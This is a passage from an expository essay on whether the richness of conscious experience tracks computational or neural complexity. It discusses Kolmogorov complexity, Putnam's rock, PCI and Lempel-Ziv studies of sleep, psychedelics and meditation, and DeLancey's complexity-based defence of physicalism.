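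The run up to step t has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most a few thousand bits plus K(t), by the limit on the complexity of states. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as 2^(10^11), which would take far longer to write out in full. If t is such a number, the whole run up to step t has very low Kolmogorov complexity, even though it may include billions of different minds. If richness tracked the K of the whole run, none of these minds could have a rich experience.

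The defender can reply that experience belongs to parts of the run, and that a part can be more complex than the whole. If the program that simulates a woman in the street is ten billion bits long, specifying which program on the list is hers may take about ten billion bits, so her part of the run can have a K of billions of bits. This reply is consistent, but the defender needs a way to identify which parts have experiences without assuming the answer.

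Kolmogorov complexity (K) also fails as a measure of richness for a person who develops from a simple beginning. Suppose a program simulates a universe with short laws and a simple starting state, and people evolve in it. If a few hundred bits were enough to specify when and where one of them lived, her complete state would have a low K, however varied her surroundings seemed to her. Logical depth handles this case better, because her state would contain evidence of the long history that produced it. But depth measures how much computation it takes to produce a state, and a deep state need not contain much detail.

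### Copies

Copying a program changes some measures of complexity and leaves others almost untouched. If x is a complete description of a brain, a program can print two copies by producing x and repeating it, so

K(x, x) ≤ K(x) + constant

If one brain has a complexity of a billion bits, two identical brains together have barely more than that, but the total number of computational steps doubles. A third possible measure, the sum of the separate brains' complexities, would also double.

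In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would not create any additional pain. If the universe is also infinite, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could cause any new suffering. Bostrom finds this very hard to believe.

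He also argues that Unification would undermine science. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 degrees because of chance errors. We can trust our measurement because observers who get the right answer are far more common. But if identical experiences counted only once, the two results could be equally common among experiences, and our measurement would give us no evidence of the true temperature.

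*Re: Bostrom Paper*, a mailing list reply, calls the ethical argument "wishful thinking". It suggests that ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories would still be rarer than others, which would give people a reason to care about what they do. This argument requires a way to compare the frequencies of histories when all of them occur.

Duplication doesn't conflict with the richness claim, because it changes the number of experiences and leaves the richness of each the same. If two identical women look at the same street, there is twice as much experience as with one woman, but neither sees any more cars or shop signs. K gives the right answer for richness when applied to each brain separately, but if Bostrom is right, it underestimates the total amount of experience when applied to both brains together. Mahoney's measure has the same problem when applied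 to two agents as a single system, because a second identical change adds almost nothing to K(S2|S1).

Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. Someone splits every wire lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation, then moves the halves apart. He argues that the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to different inputs. If the insulation covers only some of the circuits, only part of the experience may exist twice.

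Bostrom describes a stranger kind of partial experience in computers with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate has a 99% chance of giving the correct output, and on one run they all happen to do so. He thinks the computer may then have a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one. There would be less of the experience, just as there is less pain when one person has a particular pain than when two people do, but it would not be dimmer or less detailed. As the gates became less reliable, the quantity would fall smoothly to zero.

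On the lucky run, the computer passes through exactly the same states as a perfect computer, so measures of the run, including its Kolmogorov complexity, stay the same. If richness tracks these measures, it does not change either, which agrees with Bostrom. Measures of causal structure such as Φ would usually fall, because unreliable gates determine one another's states less strongly. If Bostrom is right, this fall would not mean that the experience was less detailed.

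Fractional experiences also weaken one of Chalmers's arguments for organizational invariance. In another version of the chip thought experiment, Chalmers argues that a man called Joe would notice if his experience faded from bright red to dull pink. Bostrom replies that the amount of Joe's experience might fall while its quality stayed the same, so there would be nothing for him to notice. He adds that Chalmers's conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

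### Putnam's rock

All of these cases assume that there is a fact about which program a system runs. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. Chalmers describes Putnam's example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and other outside influences constantly affect it. Suppose a two-state automaton goes through the sequence ABABABA. If we label all the rock's states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the rest "B", the rock goes through ABABABA too. The same method works for much more complicated automata, and Searle similarly claimed that his wall implements the program WordStar.

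If Putnam is right, the richness claim makes no definite prediction. The rock would run both the simplest possible program and a simulation of a woman in a busy street, so the claim would imply that the rock's experience has every degree of richness at once.

Chalmers first objects that the rock doesn't move reliably from A to B. A slightly different gust of wind could have put it in a state that has neither label. The rock also fails his condition about transitions that never occur, because nothing ensures that it would have made the right ones.

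But Chalmers shows that Putnam's argument is fairly easy to repair. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The system then implements every automaton that has no inputs, because the dial settings can represent starting points that never came up. To implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, the system also needs the right behaviour and a record of the inputs it has received. The machine that always outputs 0 would therefore implement the prime tester if it had a dial and a record of its inputs.

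Chalmers's solution is to describe computations in more detail. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, such as memory cells. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system, and the regions affect one another as the components do. Very few systems meet this condition for a complicated automaton. A rock, for example, has no regions that interact like the neurons in a brain.

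This condition makes implementation depend on many things that never happen. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system goes through the same series of states, over a limited period, as a given automaton running a given program. If experience depended only on what actually happened, this would revive the problem. Chalmers mentions a related worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, which resembles the problem of silent neurons in IIT. Blocking an inactive connection in a brain seems unlikely to change the person's experience, yet on Chalmers's account the brain would no longer implement quite the same computation.

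### Charging for the decoding

Another way to exclude the rock is to consider how much of the computation the observer does in interpreting it. Percy says that finding a program in a wall is almost the same as running it oneself, because the observer must supply a new interpretation for each new step.

Kolmogorov complexity makes it possible to measure part of this work. Let m be a record of a woman's brain activity for one second, and let r be a record of the rock's activity during the same second. The decoding program turns r into m, and the charge for it is

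K(m|r) / K(m)

The ratio is near 0 if the rock's states supply almost all the information about her brain activity, and near 1 if the decoding program has to supply it. Suppose K(m) is a billion bits. For a computer that simulates her brain, the decoding program might need 100,000 bits to specify which parts of memory represent which neurons, giving a ratio of 0.0001. For the rock, the program would have to contain nearly the whole record of her brain activity, so the ratio would be close to 1. A defender could then credit each system with K(m) − K(m|r) bits of the computation's complexity, which is almost nothing for the rock.

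The defender has to limit the decoding program's running time as well as penalize its length. Otherwise, a switched-off hard disk might contain a program that simulates her brain, along with all the necessary data. A short decoding program could run the simulation and produce m, so the disk would have a ratio near 0 although it computes nothing. A detailed film of her brain activity would still be quick and easy to decode, so to exclude it the defender also needs Chalmers's condition about what the system would have done in other circumstances.

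Calculating K(m|r) also requires translating the rock's physical states into a string of 0s and 1s. A convenient translation could hide some of the decoding, much as a convenient programming language can hide part of a program. The proposal works best for extreme cases, in which no reasonable translation would change the result.

### What computational theories have to give up

Even a system that obviously computes something can implement several algorithms at once. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, considers this a threat to the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, because one system might implement automata that correspond to different minds. Percy divides the problem into three choices that physics doesn't seem to settle: where the system ends, which of its features are the inputs and outputs, and what their values mean.

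Percy's simplest example is a circuit with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the second is 1 when both are. A person could read the circuit as an XOR gate by looking only at the first output, as an AND gate by looking only at the second, or as an adder of two one-bit numbers by looking at both. These algorithms differ in complexity, but the circuit works the same way whichever one the person has in mind. The claim that richness tracks complexity would need a rule for choosing among them or have to apply to all of them.

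The system's boundary is harder to set. A person standing by a river exchanges heat, light and sound with it, so one can treat the two as a single system. That system may have a more complex state than the person alone, but nobody expects it to have a richer experience. In IIT, the boundary goes around the set of units with the highest φ. Percy thinks this solution has considerable drawbacks, because IIT still implies that very simple systems have faint experience, and having the highest φ doesn't add anything to what the units cause.

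According to Percy, people find computational theories attractive for three reasons: the theories let experience affect what people do, they allow minds made of many materials, and they attribute minds to some things without attributing them to nearly everything. He argues that every current computational theory has to weaken at least one of these attractions. For example, a theory could attribute minds only to things with a certain physical property, such as quantum entanglement. But a computer that only simulated entanglement would lack that property, so what a mind is made of would matter.

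Percy considers whether a theory could avoid the problem by saying that experience begins only when a computation is complex enough, as water freezes only when it is cold enough. He replies that a theorist would have to specify the mechanism and explain why it should produce a point of view. We also can't assume that large objects contain complex computations by chance. A billion grains of sand can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but they have few ways of affecting one another.

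Percy suggests that computational theorists may lose little by accepting that experience is almost everywhere. Defenders of the richness claim could accept this more easily than most, since they can say that nearly all of these experiences contain almost nothing. But they would still have to decide whether the person by the river is one system or part of a larger one, because that affects how complex the system is.

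## What brain signals show

Neuroscientists can't yet say which algorithm a person's brain is running, but they can record its electrical activity and measure how complex the recording is. Most of this research uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is usually applied to the brain's spontaneous activity, or the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which is applied to its response to a magnetic pulse.

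### Counting patterns in a signal

To find the Lempel-Ziv complexity of a string of 0s and 1s, one cuts it into pieces and counts them. The rule is to read from left to right and cut as soon as the current piece differs from every earlier one. Consider this string of 15 digits:

011011100101110

The first piece is 0 and the second is 1. The next digit is another 1, which has already occurred, so the piece continues and becomes 10. Carrying on in the same way gives seven pieces:

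0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 | 110

A string of 15 zeros gives only five pieces, which are 0, 00, 000, 0000 and 00000. The difference grows with length. For 12,000 digits, a string of zeros gives about 155 pieces, while a string of coin tosses gives well over a thousand.

The seven pieces are the numbers from 0 to 6 in binary, so a short rule generates the whole string. Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't detect this rule, just as gzip doesn't detect the rule that generates the digits of π. A high score therefore doesn't show that a signal came from a complex process.

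Researchers have to turn a brain recording into a string of 0s and 1s before they can cut it into pieces and count them. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses of ketamine*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. They estimated the signal's strength at 90 places in the brain 600 times a second and divided the recordings into two-second segments, which gave 1,200 numbers per place in each segment. They replaced each number with 1 if it was above that place's average and 0 if it was below. They then combined the digits from ten places into one string of 12,000, counted its pieces, and divided by the count for the same digits in random order. The result is close to 0 for a very repetitive signal and close to 1 for a random one.

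If a source's statistics stay the same, the Lempel-Ziv complexity of a long recording from it is proportional to the source's entropy. Researchers therefore often treat Lempel-Ziv complexity as an estimate of entropy, and many call it "signal diversity".

### Measuring the response to a pulse

Spontaneous activity can look complex because the brain is doing something complicated or because the recording is noisy. PCI reduces this problem by measuring only the activity that a pulse sets off. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced the method.

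The researchers hold a magnetic coil against a person's head and deliver a brief pulse, which activates the cortex beneath it. Electrodes on the scalp record the voltage for the next 300 milliseconds, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers average the responses to 150 or so pulses, so that activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out. From the average they estimate which parts of the cortex were active at each moment. They then make a table with a row for each part and a column for each moment, and enter a 1 wherever the activity was significantly higher than before the pulse. Finally they calculate

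PCI = c log₂ L / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns that a version of the Lempel-Ziv method finds in the table, and L is the number of entries. H is the entropy of a single entry, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the proportion of 1s. The formula compares the table with a random one of the same size and the same proportion of 1s. Suppose a table has a million entries and a tenth of them are 1s. A random table like this would have about 23,500 patterns, so if the brain's response has 11,750, its PCI is 0.5.

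PCI is low if the pulse affects only a small area or affects a large area uniformly. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.51 when awake. During deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the sleeping cortex for a few hundred milliseconds, but so uniformly that PCI rose only to 0.23.

Casali and his co-workers made 208 recordings of 52 people, 20 of whom had severe brain injuries. The table gives the range of PCI in each condition.

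| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Dreaming (REM) sleep | 1 | 0.46 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 6 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 6 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 6 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake, with no sign of awareness) | 6 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
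| Minimally conscious state (some signs of awareness) | 6 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Recovering from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware, but able to move only the eyes) | 2 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

No healthy person had a PCI value above 0.31 when unconscious or below 0.44 when fully awake. The patients with locked-in syndrome could hardly move, yet their values were normal for someone awake, so PCI doesn't just measure how much a person can do.

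A larger study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016), supported these results. It began with 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious. One PCI cutoff separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error, although the researchers had chosen the cutoff to fit these same people. They then applied it to patients who couldn't communicate. It classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, along with 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state. Those nine may have had experiences they couldn't show, but nobody could confirm this by asking them.

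PCI may fall because neurons briefly fall silent after the pulse, which interrupts the chain of causes and effects that the pulse started. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* describes recordings of unresponsive patients whose neurons fell silent in this way, as neurons do in deep sleep. The complexity of the response stopped growing after about 197 milliseconds, compared with 272 in healthy people who were awake. It tended to stop growing earlier in patients whose neurons fell silent earlier, which supports this explanation.

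These studies are good evidence that consciousness goes with a complex response to a pulse, but much weaker evidence that richer experience goes with a more complex response. In the 2013 study, PCI did not differ between people with their eyes open and closed, although closing their eyes must have removed most of the visual detail from their experience. The intermediate values for minimally conscious patients could mean that their experiences contain less detail, but they could also mean that these patients drift in and out of consciousness or that their consciousness differs from a healthy person's in some other way.

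### Psychedelic drugs

Psychedelic drugs offer a better test of richness because people stay awake while their experience changes greatly. Many report vivid patterns, elaborate scenes and a flood of new associations.

Schartner and colleagues re-analysed recordings from three earlier experiments, in which 15 people took LSD, 19 took ketamine and 14 took psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. Everyone also took a placebo on another occasion. Lempel-Ziv complexity was higher on LSD and ketamine than on the placebo. This was the first time measures of this kind had exceeded their normal waking values. Complexity also rose in most people on psilocybin, but the increase was not statistically significant.

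All three drugs weaken the alpha rhythm, a regular wave of about ten cycles a second. A weaker rhythm makes the signal less repetitive, which raises Lempel-Ziv complexity on its own. To correct for this, the researchers compared each recording with scrambled copies that kept the recording's strength at each frequency. After the correction, complexity at individual places in the brain was still higher in all 19 people on ketamine, 14 of the 15 on LSD and 12 of the 14 on psilocybin.

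The link with what people experienced was less consistent. Participants rated 14 statements, such as "My imagination was extremely vivid" and "I felt like I was floating". For ketamine and psilocybin, people with higher total ratings tended to show larger increases in complexity, with correlations above 0.5. For LSD there was no correlation, perhaps because people rated the peak of the experience, which came well before the scan. In a group of 14, about 7% of pairs of unrelated measurements would show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, by chance, and the researchers examined many pairs. The total rating is also a poor measure of richness, because a person could feel that they were floating and fear losing control without experiencing more detail.

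*Human brain effects of DMT assessed via EEG-fMRI* has the same limitation, because it measured how intense the experience was, and an intense experience can contain very little detail. People on the psychedelic DMT rated the intensity during the experience, so they didn't have to rely on memory, and Lempel-Ziv complexity rose more when the experience was more intense.

If psychedelics make experience richer and PCI tracks richness, psychedelics should raise PCI. Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023) tested this in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, giving 22 people psilocybin on one day and a placebo on another, two weeks apart. The drug had strong effects, raising ratings on ten of eleven scales, including those for simple and complex imagery. Yet PCI did not change significantly at any of the three places where the researchers applied the pulse.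 Neither PCI nor Lempel-Ziv complexity had a correlation as strong as 0.5 with any scale.

Spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity did rise on psilocybin, but only when people's eyes were closed. Ort and colleagues take this to mean that psilocybin makes brain activity more chaotic without changing the complexity of its causal interactions. But they measured PCI only with people's eyes open, when Lempel-Ziv complexity hadn't risen significantly either, so the contrast between the two measures is less clear than it first appears.

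Ketamine provides a more convincing contrast. A smaller experiment, *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, found that low doses of ketamine raised spontaneous signal diversity and left PCI unchanged. Schartner's group had also found a rise in diversity when people's eyes were open. At larger doses of ketamine, people become unresponsive, but their PCI stays close to its waking value. This fits the view that PCI indicates whether someone is conscious, since people under ketamine can have dreamlike experiences while cut off from their surroundings.

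*Restructuring consciousness* draws on integrated information theory to argue that psychedelics should reduce the cause-effect information that individual parts of the brain specify, even as entropy rises, and suggests testing this with magnetic pulses. The stable PCI values don't support such a reduction, but they don't rule it out, because PCI is only a stand-in for Φ.

Ketamine raises Lempel-Ziv complexity but not PCI, so the two can't both be reliable measures of richness. If experience on ketamine is richer than normal, PCI should have risen too. If it is only stranger, Lempel-Ziv complexity rises without any increase in richness.

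### Ordinary waking experience

Drugs change many things besides richness, including mood, attention and the brain's rhythms. Comparing different experiences in awake people who have taken no drugs can avoid some of these problems.

On the placebo day of the psilocybin experiment, people's Lempel-Ziv complexity fell when they closed their eyes, as one would expect if complexity tracked the richness of experience. But closing the eyes also strengthens the alpha rhythm, and people whose alpha rhythm changed more had a larger change in complexity. The drop may therefore reflect the rhythm rather than the amount of visual detail.

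*Mindfulness meditation styles differently modulate source-level MEG microstate dynamics and complexity* compared ways of paying attention. Lempel-Ziv complexity was lowest when meditators were resting, higher when they focused on one object, and highest when they attended to whatever came up, including sounds, feelings and thoughts. The difference between the two styles fits the richness claim, because someone who attends to whatever comes up probably experiences more than someone who attends only to one object, such as their breath.

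Results from rest are harder to interpret. People at rest usually let their minds wander, and a wandering mind can be full of memories, plans and imagined conversations. In one experiment, 25 people who had never meditated tried to focus on their breath and, whenever a bell rang, reported what they were doing (*The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes*). Their brain activity was less complex when their minds were wandering. But *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* describes another study in which people whose minds wandered more often had more complex brain activity and learned more from a later training task. Both results could be correct, because the first compares moments within a person and the second compares different people. Neither study directly measured how much detail an experience contained.

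Unusual states do not always raise complexity. *Neural Correlates of the Shamanic State of Consciousness* compared 18 shamanic practitioners with 19 other people while they listened to drumming. The practitioners had lower Lempel-Ziv complexity in the gamma band (fast brain waves), and it was lowest in those who felt the most insight. Complexity across all frequencies combined did not clearly differ between the groups.

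A better experiment would show people scenes that differed only in detail, ask them how much they saw, and control for eye movements and the alpha rhythm. Even a clear result would be about brain signals, not the algorithms the brain runs. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a vast number of neurons, and reducing its readings to 0s and 1s discards most of the remaining information. Two brains could run different algorithms and produce equally complex signals, and a single brain could run the same algorithm while changes in its rhythms made its signals more or less complex. These measures can support the modest claim that richer experience accompanies more complex brain activity, but they can't show that it accompanies more complex computation.

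### Nearly empty experiences

According to the entropic brain hypothesis, richness and signal diversity should rise together. As Mago and colleagues reconstruct the argument, richer experiences contain more information and so should go with brain activity that can carry more. This assumes that the entropy of brain activity reflects the entropy of what the activity represents, but the two can differ. Suppose a group of neurons can represent "the room is quiet" with any of a million firing patterns. If the neurons switch among these patterns at random, their activity has an entropy of about 20 bits, but they always represent the same thing.

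In jhāna, a state of deep absorption from the Buddhist tradition, a meditator concentrates on one object until other sights, sounds and thoughts fade. Some people describe the deepest states as wakeful awareness with almost nothing in it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls such states minimal phenomenal experiences and suggests that only the simple experience of being alert remains. If the entropic brain hypothesis is right, brain activity in these states should have low entropy, but Mago and colleagues cite several recent studies of meditators that found high signal diversity.

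Research on meditation in general suggests the same. *Meditation and complexity* reviews studies with varied methods and results, but finds that experienced meditators consistently had more complex brain activity while meditating than at rest. Regular practice also seems to lower the complexity of their brain activity at other times. In *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics*, expert Buddhist monks had more complex brain activity than at rest both when they focused their attention and when they monitored whatever arose. But most meditation is far from empty, and a monk watching his thoughts come and go may have a richer experience than one at rest. So only recordings of the emptiest states count against the hypothesis.

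The evidence from the drug 5-MeO-DMT is more tentative. Unlike DMT, which tends to produce elaborate visions, it can leave people with no sense of self and almost nothing in their experience. Mago and colleagues mention early signs that it raises signal diversity, but say this needs confirmation. *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness* (2025) combined EEG with people's descriptions of the experience. The drug weakened the alpha rhythm over most of the scalp, which would tend to raise signal diversity by itself. People who reported losing all sense of self had EEG rhythms much like those of the other participants. But the researchers averaged each recording over the whole session and didn't ask people what they were experiencing from moment to moment, so they couldn't tell whether the brain activity came from a period with almost no content or one with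 a lot.

*Vigilance state dissociation induced by 5-MeO-DMT in mice* reports that mice given the drug had slow brain waves like those of deep sleep while they were plainly awake. In humans, slow waves usually accompany low signal diversity. The dose may not have been equivalent to a human one, and nobody knows what the mice experienced, but the result is a reason to be cautious about how the drug affects complexity.

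Defenders of the entropic brain hypothesis could question the meditators' reports. People describe jhāna only afterwards, when they may have forgotten most of it, and what seems like emptiness may have a structure that they can't put into words. Tononi says something similar about looking at a blank screen. But the hypothesis gets its support from people's reports that psychedelic experiences are rich, so its defenders would need a reason to trust those reports but not the meditators'.

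### The Complex Brain Hypothesis

Mago and colleagues accept the reports and change the measure. According to their Complex Brain Hypothesis, richness follows the complexity of the brain's beliefs about the world, not the entropy of its activity. These "beliefs" are probabilities that the brain assigns to possible causes of its sensory input, and the person need not be aware of them. If P(x) is the probability of possibility x before the brain takes the evidence into account, and Q(x) is its probability afterwards, the complexity is

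D = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)]

where the sum runs over all possibilities. D is the number of bits by which the evidence has changed the brain's beliefs. If the evidence changes nothing, D is zero, however uncertain the brain is.

A toy example shows how entropy and complexity can differ. Suppose the brain starts with several equally likely possibilities, and evidence rules some of them out.

| State | Possibilities before the evidence | Possibilities after it | Entropy of the final beliefs | Complexity, D |
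|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary waking | 8 | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Psychedelic | 64 | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Deep absorption | 64 | 64 | 6 bits | 0 bits |

Both of the unusual states have higher entropy than ordinary waking, but complexity is higher in one and lower in the other.

Mago and colleagues explain the two states by how much weight the brain gives to its expectations and its senses. They think both psychedelics and absorption weaken the brain's high-level expectations, so it considers more possibilities. On a psychedelic, sensory signals keep their influence, and without firm expectations the brain treats even small fluctuations as meaningful, so a person might see faces and patterns in a plain carpet. In absorption, the brain gives sensory signals little weight, so they don't change its beliefs and produce hardly any content. The researchers compare this to fitting a model to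 data, where a model that is too flexible fits noise as if it were structure and one that is too simple misses real differences. They also give the example of well-mixed coffee and cream, which has high entropy but looks plain from a distance.

The hypothesis fits the reports, but Mago and colleagues developed it to fit them, so it needs new evidence. Dreams could provide some. A sleeping person receives little information from the senses, so if the hypothesis is right, dreams should involve little change in belief and contain little detail. Yet people often wake from detailed dreams. A defender could answer that the dreaming brain treats signals it generates as evidence, which would also account for the visions that people on psychedelics have with their eyes closed. But researchers would then need a way to tell which internal signals count as evidence without first knowing how rich the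 experience was.

Another difficulty arises from the Ising model, a standard physical model of a magnet, which Mago and colleagues use to show that apparent complexity can be highest when entropy is intermediate. In the model, tiny magnetic elements line up at low temperatures and point in random directions at high ones. Near a critical temperature in between, they form patterns of every size. But Mago and colleagues also cite earlier work by some of their own group in which meditative absorption moved brain activity closer to a critical point. If being near that point makes brain activity more complex in the relevant sense, absorption should be rich rather than empty. They can reply that neural activity may be near a critical point while the beliefs it encodes remain simple, but the magnet example doesn't show that this happens.

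They also need to explain how absorption differs from anaesthesia, since both involve little experience of the outside world. Their diagram adds a third dimension, possibly wakefulness, which they suggest corresponds to the weight the brain gives to sensory evidence. That weight is very low under anaesthesia, but on their account it is also low in absorption, so it can't distinguish the two states by itself. They propose that absorption depends on a delicate balance between expectations and evidence, and that anaesthesia stops the brain from updating its beliefs at all.

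To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would need to work out what the brain expected, what it came to believe, and how much the two differed. Lempel-Ziv complexity measures only signals. Mago and colleagues recommend measures closer to Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Block Decomposition Method, which estimates the complexity of small blocks of data and combines the results. This might detect short rules that Lempel-Ziv complexity misses. But Kolmogorov complexity is highest for noise, so a better estimate of it for the whole signal still wouldn't separate the brain's model from random activity.

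A more practical experiment would be to measure PCI in states such as jhāna, where Mago and colleagues say its value still needs direct confirmation. If PCI stayed as high as in ordinary waking while skilled meditators reported almost no content, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't measure richness. If it fell to the level of deep sleep while they remained conscious, doctors could no longer assume that an unresponsive patient with a low value has no experience.

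## Complexity as an explanation of why experience seems mysterious

The philosopher Craig DeLancey uses complexity to explain why experience is so puzzling, rather than how rich it is. Many people feel that no physical description of the brain, however detailed, could convey what it is like to see red. DeLancey thinks they feel this because experiences are physical events that take an enormous amount of information to describe. Any theory short enough to understand leaves out most of that information, he argues, so people conclude that physics cannot fully describe experience.

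A 2007 paper by DeLancey defends the hypothesis that experiences "may be very complex information states", according to its abstract on PhilPeople. In *Consciousness as Complex Event* (2023), he develops this hypothesis into a general defence of physicalism. He measures the complexity of a brain event by its Kolmogorov complexity, which he calls descriptive complexity. His view doesn't imply that richer experiences are more complex. Seeing a blank wall and seeing a busy street could both be far too complex for current theories to capture, even if they were equally complex.

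DeLancey (2012), in *Consciousness and the superfunctionality claim*, illustrates the idea with fear. Suppose we define fear as a state that danger causes and that makes a person want to escape. We can still ask whether anything that fits this definition would actually feel afraid, and the question seems to stay open however detailed the definition is. Some philosophers infer that fear must be more than a set of causes and effects. DeLancey replies that the question would seem just as open if fear were only a very complex set of causes and effects. He also challenges his opponents to explain why the experiences that seem most mysterious go with such extensive and complex physical activity. They can answer that unconscious brain activity, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, is also extensive and complex, yet few people find it mysterious in the same way.

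### The incompressibility cost principle

DeLancey's main tool is what he calls the incompressibility cost principle. If a theory T is much simpler than a phenomenon P, then anyone who uses T to explain P needs at least

K(P) − K(T)

bits of further information. Suppose a theory of colour vision takes a million bits to write down, and a complete description of a person's brain as they see red takes a billion. Explaining that brain event would then require at least 999 million bits in addition to the theory. DeLancey thinks current theories of consciousness are much simpler than the experiences they are about. If so, they would seem inadequate even if experience were entirely physical.

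### Mary's room

DeLancey applies this principle to the best-known argument against physicalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Frank Jackson gave the argument its classic form in 1982 and 1986. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about how people see colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Because she already had all the physical information, Jackson concluded that some information is not physical and that physicalism is therefore false.

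DeLancey's answer involves a theory, two descriptions and a limit:

- T is the physical theory of colour vision that Mary learns in the room.
- H₁ is a description of the relevant physical features of her brain just before she sees red.
- H₂ is a description of those features while she sees red.
- L is the most information that her theoretical understanding can hold.

He argues that T and H₁ might together entail H₂, and that anyone who grasped both would see that the physical account leaves nothing out. But K(T) and K(H₁) are both far greater than L, so Mary can't grasp them. She can't work out what red is like for roughly the same reason that nobody can multiply a pair of million-digit numbers in their head. On his view, the story's assumption that a human being could have all the relevant physical information is false.

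The cost principle supports this answer only in part. If H₂ takes a billion bits, T and H₁ can't both be short, but T could take a million bits and H₁ nearly all the rest. Mary could then know the entire theory of colour vision and lack only the details of one brain. She still couldn't derive H₂, but it would be surprising if those details were all she needed to know how red looks.

### Pain, zombies and large numbers

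DeLancey (2012) claims in *The modal arguments and the complexity of consciousness* that two other famous arguments also fail if experiences are very complex physical events. In the first, Saul Kripke argues that if pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, neither could exist without the other, yet it seems that either could. It also seems that heat could exist without the motion of molecules, but Kripke thinks people who believe they are imagining this are really imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat. He thinks this explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

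Chalmers's argument, the second, concerns zombies, creatures physically identical to us that have no experience. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, he says such arguments should start from a gap in what we can know or conceive, infer something about what is possible, and only then conclude something about what exists. If zombies are conceivable and therefore possible, the physical facts don't guarantee experience.

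The brain's complexity gives a reason to doubt the first step of Chalmers's argument, that zombies are conceivable. Nobody can hold a complete description of a brain in mind, so someone who thinks they are conceiving of a zombie may be overlooking a contradiction. Similarly, a person might think they can conceive of 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 as a prime number. It is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287, so it couldn't have been prime, but few people would notice this without a long calculation.

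The comparison is a good reason to distrust our impressions of what we can conceive when the facts are complicated. But mathematicians know what kind of calculation exposes the mistake about the number, and nobody knows how to expose a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. Moreover, Chalmers is concerned with what an ideal reasoner could conceive, and such a reasoner would have no trouble with long descriptions. DeLancey therefore has to claim that the ideal reasoner would find a contradiction, and the length of the description is no evidence of that.

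### Photons and slot machines

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who reviewed DeLancey's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, denies that high Kolmogorov complexity makes things mysterious. He imagines sending a single photon towards a half-silvered mirror, which is equally likely to deflect it or let it through. Detectors record which path it takes. After N repetitions, the list of results will almost certainly have a complexity of about N bits, like a list of coin tosses.

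The cost principle therefore implies that for a million photons, quantum theory needs nearly a million bits of further information to explain the results. McQueen disagrees, because the starting conditions are the same every time and one short description covers all the trials. He thinks this description and quantum theory explain the results well enough. Nobody becomes more puzzled as the list of results gets longer. He says that if complexity made things mysterious, we would find slot machines mysterious.

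DeLancey could insist that quantum theory explains only why about half the photons get through, not why they produced this exact sequence. Explaining the sequence would then take about a million more bits, as the principle requires. But people don't find the sequence mysterious in the way they do experience, so the principle would no longer help explain why experience seems mysterious.

He could also switch to a measure that gives random data a low score, such as sophistication. McQueen argues that this wouldn't solve the problem, because science deals with many phenomena that are complex on any measure and still seem physically explainable. His examples include what Chalmers calls the "easy problems" of consciousness, such as how the brain tells stimuli apart and controls behaviour. Chalmers (1995) expects the details to take a century or two of difficult work, but he sees every reason to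 believe that the ordinary methods of cognitive science will succeed.

### Gaps in the proof

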